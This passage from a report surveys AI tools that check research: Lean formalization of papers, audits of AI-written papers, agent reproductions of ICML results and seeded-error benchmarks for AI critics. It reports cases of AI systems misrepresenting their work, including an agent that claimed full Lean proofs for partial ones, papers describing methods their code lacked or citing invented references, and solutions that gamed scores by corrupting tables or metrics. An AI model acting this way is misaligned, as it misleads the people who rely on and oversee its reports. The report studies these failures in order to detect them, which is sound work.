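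The reports were less reliable than the verdicts they were based on. The fact-checker found 9 to 25 problems in each first draft, including suggested corrections that no reviewer had proposed.

### The same model without KAPPA

She and Wang also gave the three papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, once as an agent that could run Lean and once as a chat without tools. Both setups found the published errors.

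| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results classified correctly, of 23 | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Verdicts with a faithful Lean proof and no conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption or restriction, or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The agent reported two theorems as proved in Lean when its files covered only some of the cases, and it did not mention this restriction in its summary. She and Wang discovered this only by reading every file. The agent had no separate reviewer to compare its statements with the paper, and it was not required to list its assumptions.

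The chat classified one more result correctly than the agent, although the chat could only read. On these papers, Lean's main benefit was therefore evidence that others can recheck, rather than more accurate verdicts. The first row of the table also favors KAPPA, because the answers used for grading included problems that She and Wang confirmed after KAPPA found them. A problem that all three methods missed would not have lowered any score.

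### Formal Papers

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a much larger collection of formalized research. According to the project's website, the Lean kernel has checked the formalizations and none contains `sorry`, but people still need to verify whether the statements match the papers and whether the project has correctly formulated the major theorems the papers cite.

The collection contains 25,031 papers, 90% of them from 2021 to 2026, according to miho's Czech news item *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*. The AI reports refuting main results in about 4% of the papers and has smaller remarks on 75%. A Chinese report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), puts the number of papers with refuted results at 1,109. It adds that Gemini 4 wrote the formalizations, and that labels on the records show that agents had reviewed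 the work but nobody had contacted the authors.

These figures are not error rates, because a counterexample refutes only the formal statement, which may omit a condition in the paper or be based on an outdated version of it. Nobody has yet published what share of the 1,109 refutations reveal a real error.

At least one smaller finding is real. Zeilberger (2026) confirmed that the project had found a faulty step in his proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The lemma is true, which he thinks is probably why the referees read the passage too quickly.

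Authors have not publicly confirmed the other reported examples, which vary in how far the AI could repair them:

- A paper on Bayesian learning assumes that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI gave a function that approaches zero but never reaches it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected results.
- A 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* claims that certain averages approach 1. In the AI's counterexample, their real part stays at one half. The AI offered a repair using a different approximation, but it also found further problems that it did not repair.
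- A paper from a 2026 computer science conference adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. The AI objects that the rule already follows from the existing ones. It disputes three claims and offers no repair.

Experts disagree about the value of formalization at this speed. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written before the project appeared, supports a large coordinated effort but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Zeilberger finds some of the project's Lean code sloppy but calls this kind of work "undeniably useful" and would welcome such careful referee reports on his own papers.

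## Checking experiments by rerunning them and tracing claims to files

No program can certify an experiment the way Lean's kernel certifies a proof, but programs can check parts of one. It helps to ask four separate questions:

1. Does the code run?
2. Does it produce the reported number?
3. Does it do what the paper says it does?
4. Does the number support the paper's claim?

A computer can check whether the code runs and gives the right number, once someone has supplied the data and decided how much the number may vary between runs. A critic must judge whether the code fits the description and whether the number supports the claim. Scripts can help with parts of this, for example by comparing a setting in the paper with the one in the configuration file.

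A paper can do well on the mechanical questions and badly on the others. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes an AI-written paper on scheduling database transactions that reported a score of 3,311. Rerunning its code gave an average of 3,214, which is 3% less. But the AI-written paper described a method that replaced a full simulation with a quick estimate, and the code ran the full simulation at every step. Other parts of the description were also made up.

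### ScientistOne's loop

ScientistOne is a Google system that reads the literature on a problem, searches for a solution and writes a paper about it. Before writing the paper, it drafts an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag. The tag points to the evidence, such as a line in the experiment's log, a file of scores or a reference. The outline then goes through a loop:

1. *Ground* runs fixed checks without a model. It confirms that the tagged files exist and that the reported score matches the best run. It also checks that each competing method's score has a source or carries the label "estimated".
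2. *Critic* is a model call that looks for faults the fixed checks cannot find, such as exaggerated claims, contradictions, missing comparisons and unfair baselines.
3. *Resolve* is a model call that rewrites the outline in response to both sets of objections. It drops or softens claims that lack support.

Resolve is therefore an integrator, and some of the critiques it merges come from ordinary code. The loop ends when no objections remain, when their number stops falling, or after two rounds. If too few claims have support, the system abandons the paper.

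Turning the outline into prose can introduce new errors, so a separate verifier compares each claim in the draft with its source. A number passes if it is within 5% of the one in the log. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed, and at most four of the other 12 were real mismatches. The verifier had misread most of the rest. In one case it mistook the "80" in "80GB GPU" for a result.

The check on method descriptions is weaker because it measures how much their wording overlaps with the log. One finished paper described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", although its code never calls a language model.

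### Auditing papers from five systems

Meng and colleagues also built an audit for finished papers, which works on the output of any system. It makes four checks:

- *Score*: rerun the submitted code on the official evaluator and compare the result with the paper.
- *Specification*: have five model judges read the code for violations of the task's rules, such as hard-coded answers, and take the majority verdict.
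- *References*: look up every entry in academic databases.
- *Match of method to code*: have models compare the method section with the code, again by majority vote.

The team had five systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 15 papers each about problems in computer systems. The score check leaves out three papers per system because their scores depend on hardware speed.

| System | Score reproduced | Rule violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
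|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some of the wrong scores were real results from a different experiment. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported 25.39, but the submitted code scores 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment, and the model that wrote the paper could see both results. Other failures had more innocent causes. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because they needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them.

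AutoResearchClaw rarely described its code correctly because the agent that writes its papers is never given information about how the code works. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the other systems on rule violations or method descriptions, because many of its failures came from adapting it to these tasks. ScientistOne was best or joint best on every check, but the same team designed both ScientistOne and the audit, so the audit tests for the faults that ScientistOne was built to prevent.

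People reviewed the papers that failed the first three checks and removed false alarms, but nobody systematically looked for faults in the papers that passed. At least two rule violations went uncounted. In one task, a program may rearrange a table to make it cheaper for a language model to process. Papers from three systems used code that moved values under the wrong column headings, which raised the score but corrupted the table. The evaluator missed this because it counted rows and characters without checking whether values stayed in their columns. A majority of the five judges flagged the violation in AI-Researcher's paper, but only two did in DeepScientist's paper and only one in ScientistOne's own.

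A majority vote works well for faults that most judges notice. If each judge has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, and the judges err independently, a majority of five catches it only 16% of the time, while at least one of the five notices it 83% of the time. In this audit, sending every paper with a single flag to a person would have added five papers to read, including the two with the uncounted violations.

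This kind of cheating also became more common when ScientistOne could test more versions of each solution. On the same task, the share of solutions flagged for gaming the score went from about zero to about 70% when the limit rose from four versions to 20.

### Removing ScientistTwo's refinement agents

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe a later Google system that tries to improve on published machine learning methods. It has three agents for the faults in the audit above. One discards solutions that break the rules, and another searches the web for invented references so that the writing agent can replace them. The last compares the code with the manuscript and reports discrepancies, and the writing agent then corrects the method section. The team applied the same four checks with and without these agents:

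| Refinement agents in use | Score reproduced | Rule violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 19 of 1,840 | 39 of 50 |
| Rules | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 19 of 1,817 | 38 of 49 |
| Rules and references | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 38 of 49 |
| All three | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 49 of 49 |

Without the agents, every score was reproducible, because the coding agent already had instructions to supply complete scripts. But more than a fifth of the papers misdescribed their code, which rerunning the experiments would not have revealed.

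The repair changes only the paper, which is appropriate when the code is sound and the description is wrong, but it cannot fix a poor experiment. Models make both the correction and the final comparison, so the perfect result in the last column may be partly due to faults that they miss in both steps.

### Letting code decide what it can

*SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) follows a stricter rule of using code for every check that code can do. Its system of 30 agents starts with a finished study and writes the paper. For every number that may appear in the paper, an agent writes a few lines of Python that calculate it from the raw results, and the system reruns them whenever the text changes. Code also rejects claims of significance when the p-value is too high and quotations that do not appear in the cited abstract. Models check only what requires reading, such as whether a cited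 paper supports a sentence.

ScientistOne's verifier accepts a number if it is close enough to the one in the log. Recalculating the number from stored results is safer, because a paper can report a real value from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Nguyen and Bagci cite a study of agent-written papers in which most of the unsupported numbers were of this kind. But recalculation would not expose a fault in the code that produced the stored results.

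In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors, but the largest group was page layout problems, so the total is weak evidence of how well the checks catch scientific mistakes. Nguyen and Bagci's test with planted errors is more informative. They pointed five citations at the wrong papers and made six claims stronger than the evidence supported. The model auditors flagged all 11 errors in each of three repetitions, with two false alarms.

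Two people then checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent. They found one wrong number among 618, in a paper by the single agent. The most common error, which occurred five times, was a conclusion broader than the study supported. One ScientistCrew paper said that noisy labels lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. On the two studies that both systems wrote up, ScientistCrew made as many errors per paper as the single agent, while producing about 90 times as much output.

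The auditor had missed the sentence about linear classifiers because its list of approved claims included a correct claim about logistic regression, and it accepted the broader sentence as a version of that claim. Without the list, the same auditor flagged the sentence.

Nguyen and Bagci now have the system list what the study did not test. On the same five papers, the new auditor caught four of the five overbroad sentences, up from three. A purely mechanical search for the untested terms caught two. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing those sentences, so the result is only weak evidence that the new auditor is better.

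### Agent-written papers and their repositories

The ScientistCrew audit started from studies with complete results, but the files behind a paper are often incomplete. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an AI system that modifies published machine learning code to improve its results. They set aside 92 that had too little evidence to check. In 79 of these, the data or a trained model was unavailable, and the others lacked the source code or the report.

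For the remaining 96, three Claude models proposed possible faults and three of the researchers checked them. The researchers also inspected the repositories in which the models found nothing. In 28 repositories, the code did not match the report. The most common problems were an algorithm that differed substantially from its description (10 repositories) and test data or answers that leaked into training or tuning (7).

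The team used this ground truth to test its own auditor, ReAgent. In the static stage, ReAgent extracts the claims from a report and looks for the code behind each one, without running anything. In the dynamic stage, one agent plans the experiments and another runs them. The second agent may fix obstacles such as file paths but may not change the method. The team compared ReAgent with Codex and with Static-Audit, an older tool that the team adapted. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts below follow from the percentages that Shen and colleagues report.

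| | Faulty repositories flagged, of 28 | Consistent repositories flagged, of 68 | Right about whether the results reproduce, of 96 | Right in both stages, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | not tested | not tested |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 76 | 34 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 87 | 68 |

Static-Audit has perfect recall because it flags almost everything. ReAgent raises far fewer false alarms, but its false-alarm rate is still 24%, and about four in ten of its flags are wrong. ReAgent's static verdicts are right for 78% of the repositories, compared with 71% for calling every repository consistent.

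ReAgent ran the experiments to completion in 73 of the 96 repositories, but only 33 reproduced their reported numbers. The code also matched the report in only 25 of those 33. The other eight would have passed a check that only reran the code, and the static stage caught seven of them.

### Failures in long-running experiments

At Amazon, agents spent weeks designing and running new experiments to improve book recommendations. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, report on more than 220 experiments with two systems. One had three agents: a researcher that wrote the training code, a code fixer and a critic. It ran more than 60 experiments, each of which took 9 to 19 hours. The other system had a single agent, which ran more than 150 experiments of under an hour each. The team identified five ways in which they failed:

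- *Crashes and misconfigured hardware.* These affected 18% of the experiments in the three-agent system. In one run of the other system, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the evaluator ran out of time.
- *Repeating known failures.* The single agent tried training for 100 passes over the data at least six times, although its instructions said that this had failed and told it not to try again.
- *Persisting with an exhausted idea.* Both systems spent five or more experiments in a row on small variations that made no real difference.
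- *Ignoring cost.* The agents did not weigh what an experiment might teach them against the computing time it would take.
- *Fixation on the metric.* The single agent raised a score for the similarity of books within a group by creating many tiny groups, which were useless for browsing.

The code fixer reads each script before the script is run and rewrites the faulty parts. It replaced a reviewer that described the bugs for the researcher to fix. That reviewer once returned unusable output 14 times in a row. On its first use, the fixer corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than 10 hours. This check is worthwhile when a failed experiment would take a lot of time or computing. The single-agent system instead undid changes that failed.

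The critic commented only when progress had stalled, and then suggested a new direction instead of listing faults. Within three experiments after its most successful suggestion, the six recommended books included the customer's next purchase in 5.98% of cases, up from 5.48%. The team added the agents one after another while the work continued, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the overall improvement.

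No agent in either system questioned whether its metric was the right one. The three-agent system achieved 6.90% on the best of 11 evaluation dates, or 1.82 times the result of the engineers' hand-tuned version. Its average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned result. Both numbers are correct, but the average is better evidence of what the system usually achieves.

### When a result does not reproduce

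In July 2026, an American company had AI agents try to reproduce all 168 papers chosen for talks at that year's ICML, the machine learning conference. The news article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) does not name the company, but it gives the results for the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and at least 80% in only eight.

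The article also says that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced. That number appears to be what remains after subtracting the 34, so it would include papers in which a third of the claims held up. Nor does it mean that 58 papers are wrong, because a reproduction can fail for several reasons:

- *Missing or broken files.* In one of Shen and colleagues' cases, ReAgent measured an image quality of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only part of the procedure. It classified the result as "blocked", which it keeps separate from "mismatched".
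- *Withdrawn models.* Four of the ICML papers depended on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.
- *Chance and hardware.* Results can vary with the random numbers used in a run or the speed of the machine. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run.
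- *The reproducing agent's own mistakes.* For a report that claimed a score of 99.42, Codex used a simplified procedure to save computing time and concluded that nobody could verify the result. ReAgent ran the official procedure and got 99.42.

The ICML audit also found discrepancies that are harder to excuse. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. A critic can find such a discrepancy by inspecting the files, without repeating the experiment.

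A larger project shows how much the outcome depends on who does the reproducing. From July 15 to August 2, participants in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) used coding agents to test the conference's papers, and an automated judge checked their records. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

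For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Some of these conflicts may come from teams testing a claim at different scales, since many participants had only $20 of computing credit from the organizers. Others probably come from mistakes by an agent or the judge. Repeated attempts at least expose these conflicts, whereas a single audit would produce only one result, a success or a failure. Repeated attempts are better evidence if the agents cannot see the number they are trying to reproduce.

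Whether a paper meets a threshold such as "80% of claims reproduced" also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose a paper makes five claims, all true and reproducible, and an agent succeeds with each claim 60% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the paper has about a one in three chance of reaching 80%. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is 92%. To interpret such an audit, a reader needs to know how often the same agent reproduces results that other people have already confirmed.

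## Finding errors in whole papers

A critic that reviews a whole paper often has only the PDF, without the code or data behind it. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary paper, so researchers usually measure recall by planting errors.

### How a seeded-error benchmark works

Suppose a paper reports that 60 of 100 patients recovered on a new drug, compared with 45 of 100 on a placebo. A benchmark could use the paper in five steps:

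1. *Choose the paper.* It should be good enough to contain few errors of its own, and recent enough that the critic did not see it in training.
2. *Insert an error.* A person or a model changes "we assigned patients at random" to "doctors chose which patients received the drug". The trial no longer shows that the drug works, because the doctors may have chosen healthier patients.
3. *Confirm that it is an error.* Someone checks that the new text really undermines a claim.
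4. *Run the critic* on the altered paper.
5. *Match its findings to the seed.* "The drug group may have been healthier to begin with" is a catch. "The sample could be more diverse" is not.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated this procedure in *FLAWS*. They took 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025 and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims, then rewrite passages so that one claim no longer held. Further model calls removed errors that were invalid or too easy to find. Finally, the model that had written each error searched the altered paper for it, and the team discarded any error it found. This left 713 altered papers with one error each.

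A critic in this benchmark may return up to ten passages of limited length. The benchmark counts an error as caught if the wording of one passage is close enough to the seeded text, or if a model judges that the two correspond.

### What can go wrong

Some of the seeds in *FLAWS* are not errors. Human annotators inspected 118 seeds and accepted 57 of the 59 from GPT-5 and 53 of the 59 from Gemini. The rejected seeds only restated an assumption or pointed to a limitation that the paper already had.

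A seeded error can also be easier to find than a natural one. If the abstract of the drug paper still calls the trial randomized, a critic can notice the contradiction without understanding why random assignment matters. An author who had let doctors choose the patients would probably have described the trial consistently. *FLAWS* reduces this problem by letting the model edit several passages for one error. Natural errors may also come with a good argument, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes how persuasive presentation can mislead model reviewers.

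Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models quickly found nearly all of his first set, so he made some errors harder to find by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main outcome. The best system then caught 71 of the 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, including the removal of one paper's statement that it had reported all measures and exclusions.

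The benchmark's errors are spread evenly over the categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If critics are worst at the most common errors, their recall will be lower on real papers than on the benchmark.

Errors that were in a paper before seeding cause a different problem. The audit of 110 economics and political science articles described earlier found coding errors in about a quarter of them. If an evaluator counts every finding except the seed as a false alarm, reporting a real error lowers a critic's precision. If the critic can list only ten passages, it may also lower recall, because listing the real error can leave no room for the seed.

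Matching can give too much credit to vague or very long reviews. About 91% of the catches that automatic matching counted in *FLAWS* were real, based on cases where two human annotators agreed. Litvak's matching had no limit on review length, and GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on his ten papers to catch 66 errors. He did not measure how many of the comments were wrong. At the extreme, seven of the 14 complete model runs in *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on financial statements, had perfect recall because they marked every statement as wrong.

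### Which model, and which prompt

On *FLAWS*, GPT-5 had the highest recall of five leading models from 2025, at 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 19.8%. When only the top three passages counted, GPT-5's recall fell to 19.2%.

A year later, Zubeldia and colleagues tested newer models on 357 errors in 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors per copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. The errors range from subtle, such as a small numerical mismatch between the abstract and the body, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. A panel of three models from different companies judged which errors each review caught.

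The table gives recall for two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and a 978-line prompt based on SKEPTHICAL's instructions. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and fetch papers, used Claude Opus 4.7 here.

| | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
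| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| SKEPTHICAL | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points. The long prompt narrowed the gap by helping the weaker models most. It also changed how Claude Code used its tools. In the astrophysics reviews, the agent wrote 21 scripts with the long prompt and none with the one-sentence prompt.

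Even with the long prompt, Claude Code never fetched a cited paper. SKEPTHICAL has to fetch them, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning it had no such advantage, perhaps because the models' training covered that literature well enough for them to spot a false description of a paper.

SKEPTHICAL leads overall in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5 came within two points of it in both fields when the team gave the model a shorter version of the long prompt. A user with access to the best model may therefore gain more from a well-written prompt than from an elaborate pipeline, except where the pipeline forces a step that the model would otherwise skip.

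To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues ran every system on unaltered copies of the papers and judged each flag, so that a system could get credit for finding a real error. For most systems, they judged fewer than 10% of flags clearly false. The rate was much higher for flags about mathematics, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. The overall rates are probably too low, because the team counted ambiguous flags separately and set aside tentative ones before judging.

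### CRED and the 99% figure

The highest recall so far comes from empirical economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies, far too many to review by hand. To test whether models could review them, they wrote CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, and built a benchmark on it.

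In papers with one error each, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about 83%. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. As of September 2026, the two-error test covered 18 of the benchmark's 80 configurations and did not include every new model, so the 99% recall should not be applied to papers with several errors. Even if recall did not fall, finding every error in a paper would be harder than finding one. A critic with an independent 5/6 chance of finding each error would find all the errors in a five-error paper only 40% of the time. With a 99% chance of finding each error, it would find all five 95% of the time.

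An expert also judged whether flags were real, but those flags came from a different model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott chose it. A later model could have raised its recall partly by flagging more, and the precision study can't rule this out.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the models' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to be used for deciding when a human check is unnecessary. If a critic's scores were well calibrated, about 90% of the flags it gave 90% confidence would be real errors, and a person could concentrate on the uncertain ones.

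The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations made up largely of open-weight models were especially good value. The cost of having people check the flags has not fallen in the same way, so precision matters more as the models' share of the total cost shrinks.

### Why the figures differ

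In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and tested it on 90 planted errors.

| Benchmark | Field | Seeds per altered paper | Critic | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 1 | GPT-5 | 39% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Machine learning | 6 | Checker based on GPT-5 | 60% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 10 | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71% |
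| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | usually 4 | SKEPTHICAL | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 4 | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Policy evaluation | 1 | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

Models improved a great deal between 2025 and July 2026, and the rise within CRED is good evidence of this because the benchmark is the same. But the first two rows use the same model on papers from the same field and still differ by 21 points. The difficulty of the errors probably explains much of this gap. *FLAWS* removed errors that the inserting model could find. This was its last filter, and GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors that had reached it. The errors Bianchi and colleagues studied include miscalculations and typos in formulas. Their checker also reads each paper in two stages, which may explain some of the gap.

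Recall also varies by field. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt had a recall of 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, although different models inserted the errors in the two fields. CRED covers only one type of study and the errors in its codebook, which makes the task more predictable than looking for any error in an arbitrary paper. The 64% recall in the AAAI-26 benchmark comes from a different mix of errors. These figures are useful for ranking critics within one benchmark, but not for estimating what share of the errors in a new paper a critic would find.

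### Errors in 2,500 published papers

Bianchi and colleagues built their checker mainly to look for errors that nobody had planted. One GPT-5 call looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. A second call rechecks each reported mistake and removes those it considers false positives. Checking a paper costs less than 50 cents.

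The team ran it on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, a machine learning journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of them. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics.

The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor, but in a 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results, and a 2021 paper contained a false theorem.

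Many of the false flags came from converting PDFs to text. One paper correctly gave an error bound that shrank in proportion to 1/√n, but the conversion lost the square root sign and the checker flagged 1/n as an error. Another paper defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker treated Z as something else, probably because other papers use the letter differently.

The abstract of *To Err Is Human* misstates how often the checker proposed a correct fix for the mistakes it identified. It gives the figure as 75.8%, but that is the share of proposed fixes that were correct (157 of 207). The checker offered no fix for 33 of the 240 confirmed mistakes the team considered, so it correctly fixed about 65% of them.

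### What a count of flags means

A count of flags includes false ones and leaves out the errors that the critic missed. If precision and recall are known, a rough estimate of the real number is

real errors ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall.

For the 2,500 papers, this gives 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 errors per paper. In an average paper, the checker would have found 3.9 of these, missed 2.6 and raised 0.8 false flags. The estimate depends heavily on whether planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the checker's recall on real errors were only 30%, the estimate would be 13 errors per paper. The precision is also uncertain, because the team took all 60 papers from those in which the checker had flagged a potentially serious mistake.

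The same caution applies to the rise in flags at NeurIPS, from an average of 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because the team also found one in the first ten pages. But even if papers from both years had the same number of errors, a checker with constant precision would produce the same increase if its recall were 50% on the older papers and 78% on the newer ones. Planting the same errors in papers from each year would test this, as with the mathematics papers that Gehrunger's team searched for counterexamples.

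Counts of "major" errors are harder to interpret, because a person may agree that a flag has some basis but not that the error is major. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the project had screened about 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that it had examined in more detail.

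Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first was that a paper had wrongly said its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. A few papers are too small a sample to estimate precision, but they are enough to show that the total number of claims should not be reported as a number of errors.

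Reviews of economics papers have found similar totals. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in The Economist about 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted. The company Refine reviewed them with several models, and a person checked the results for serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. An AI verifier also scanned the 1,000 AI-written papers from the CRED project and reported a severe error in 842. The two reviews used different checkers, and The Economist says they are not directly comparable, so the figures don't show that AI-written papers are eight times as likely to be seriously wrong.

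A problem flagged by AI models is still unconfirmed after another model has reviewed it. Cowen (2026), in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, quotes an audit of 138 papers that reports 2,035 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra examined each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute their findings and kept those it could not refute. This is a sensible way to remove weak objections, but the third agent can also be wrong, so the 2,035 problems should count as allegations until people have checked a sample of them. According to 新智元, Google DeepMind's repository for *Formal Papers* carries a similar warning.

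### Deep Review

A false flag does less harm when only the author sees it. Google's Deep Review, which opened to the public on October 14, 2026, gives researchers feedback on their own manuscripts. *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the tool looks for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims, and that Google gave feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts in pilots before the launch. Anyone can get two free reviews a week.

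Deep Review grew out of the Paper Assistant Tool, which ICML authors used before submitting. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes the tool's first pilot, for the theoretical computer science conference STOC.

Torres (2026), in *No. 030*, reports that the earlier tool found 26 of the 29 known proof errors (89.7%) in a benchmark of 26 papers, compared with 16 (55.2%) for a single prompt to Gemini. With so few errors, the tool's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%. Known errors in real papers are more natural than deliberately planted ones, but they may be easier to find, since someone had already found them. Models may also have read about them in training, which could inflate the measured recall.

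Pilot users also said the tool sometimes challenged correct proofs. An author can often dismiss such a challenge quickly, but an editor or reader would have to work through the proof first. In *A review of Google's AI paper checker* (Byrnes, 2026), an independent reviewer calls Deep Review "impressive, flawed, and historic".

### Who verifies the verifier

Every figure above depends on someone's judgement of what counts as an error. Researchers need ground truth to measure a verifier, but establishing it takes a verifier, which may also be unreliable. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott recognize this as a version of an older problem in economics, how to assess a monitor, which Rahman studied in 2012.

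Zubeldia and colleagues use SKEPTHICAL's mathematics module to decide whether a flag about mathematics is false, but SKEPTHICAL is also one of the systems their benchmark tests. If the module makes a mistake when reviewing a paper, it may repeat that mistake when judging the resulting flag.

Leaving the final decision to people does not solve the problem. In a study described in *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, specialists with PhD-level expertise verified claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. They were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

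Evaluators can make each check much easier than the one before it. Confirming that a planted change is an error takes far less work than finding every error in a paper. Some naturally occurring errors are also easy to confirm once found. For example, one of the researchers working with Bianchi showed that the theorem in the 2021 paper was false by constructing two different graphs, each with two unconnected points, that have the same representation. A reader can verify this with a few lines of arithmetic.

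Researchers can check a random sample of the flags that need judgement, and include some cases with known answers to measure the checkers' accuracy. Suppose the people who confirmed 83.2% of the GPT-5 flags were right 90% of the time, for real and false flags alike. If *p* is the true precision, they would confirm 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the flags, which equals 83.2% when *p* is about 91.5%. But if they tended to accept any confident explanation, the true precision would be lower than 83.2%. Known false flags in the sample would reveal that tendency. When a critic and the answer key disagree, researchers can also recheck the key, as Farrag did for the code benchmarks.

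*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using agents for economic theory, treats each of the verifier's findings as a lead for a person to follow up. If the verifier finds nothing, the guide says, this means only that it failed to refute the claim in the attempts it made.

A critic's clean report is stronger evidence that a paper is sound when the critic has high recall. Suppose half of all papers contain a serious error, and a critic flags 20% of the sound ones. With 99% recall, only about 1% of the papers it passes have a serious error, but with 60% recall, a third do. Before relying on clean reports, a research group can check the critic's recall by planting a few typical errors in its own drafts and counting how many the critic finds.

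## What the critic is shown: missing evidence and leaked information

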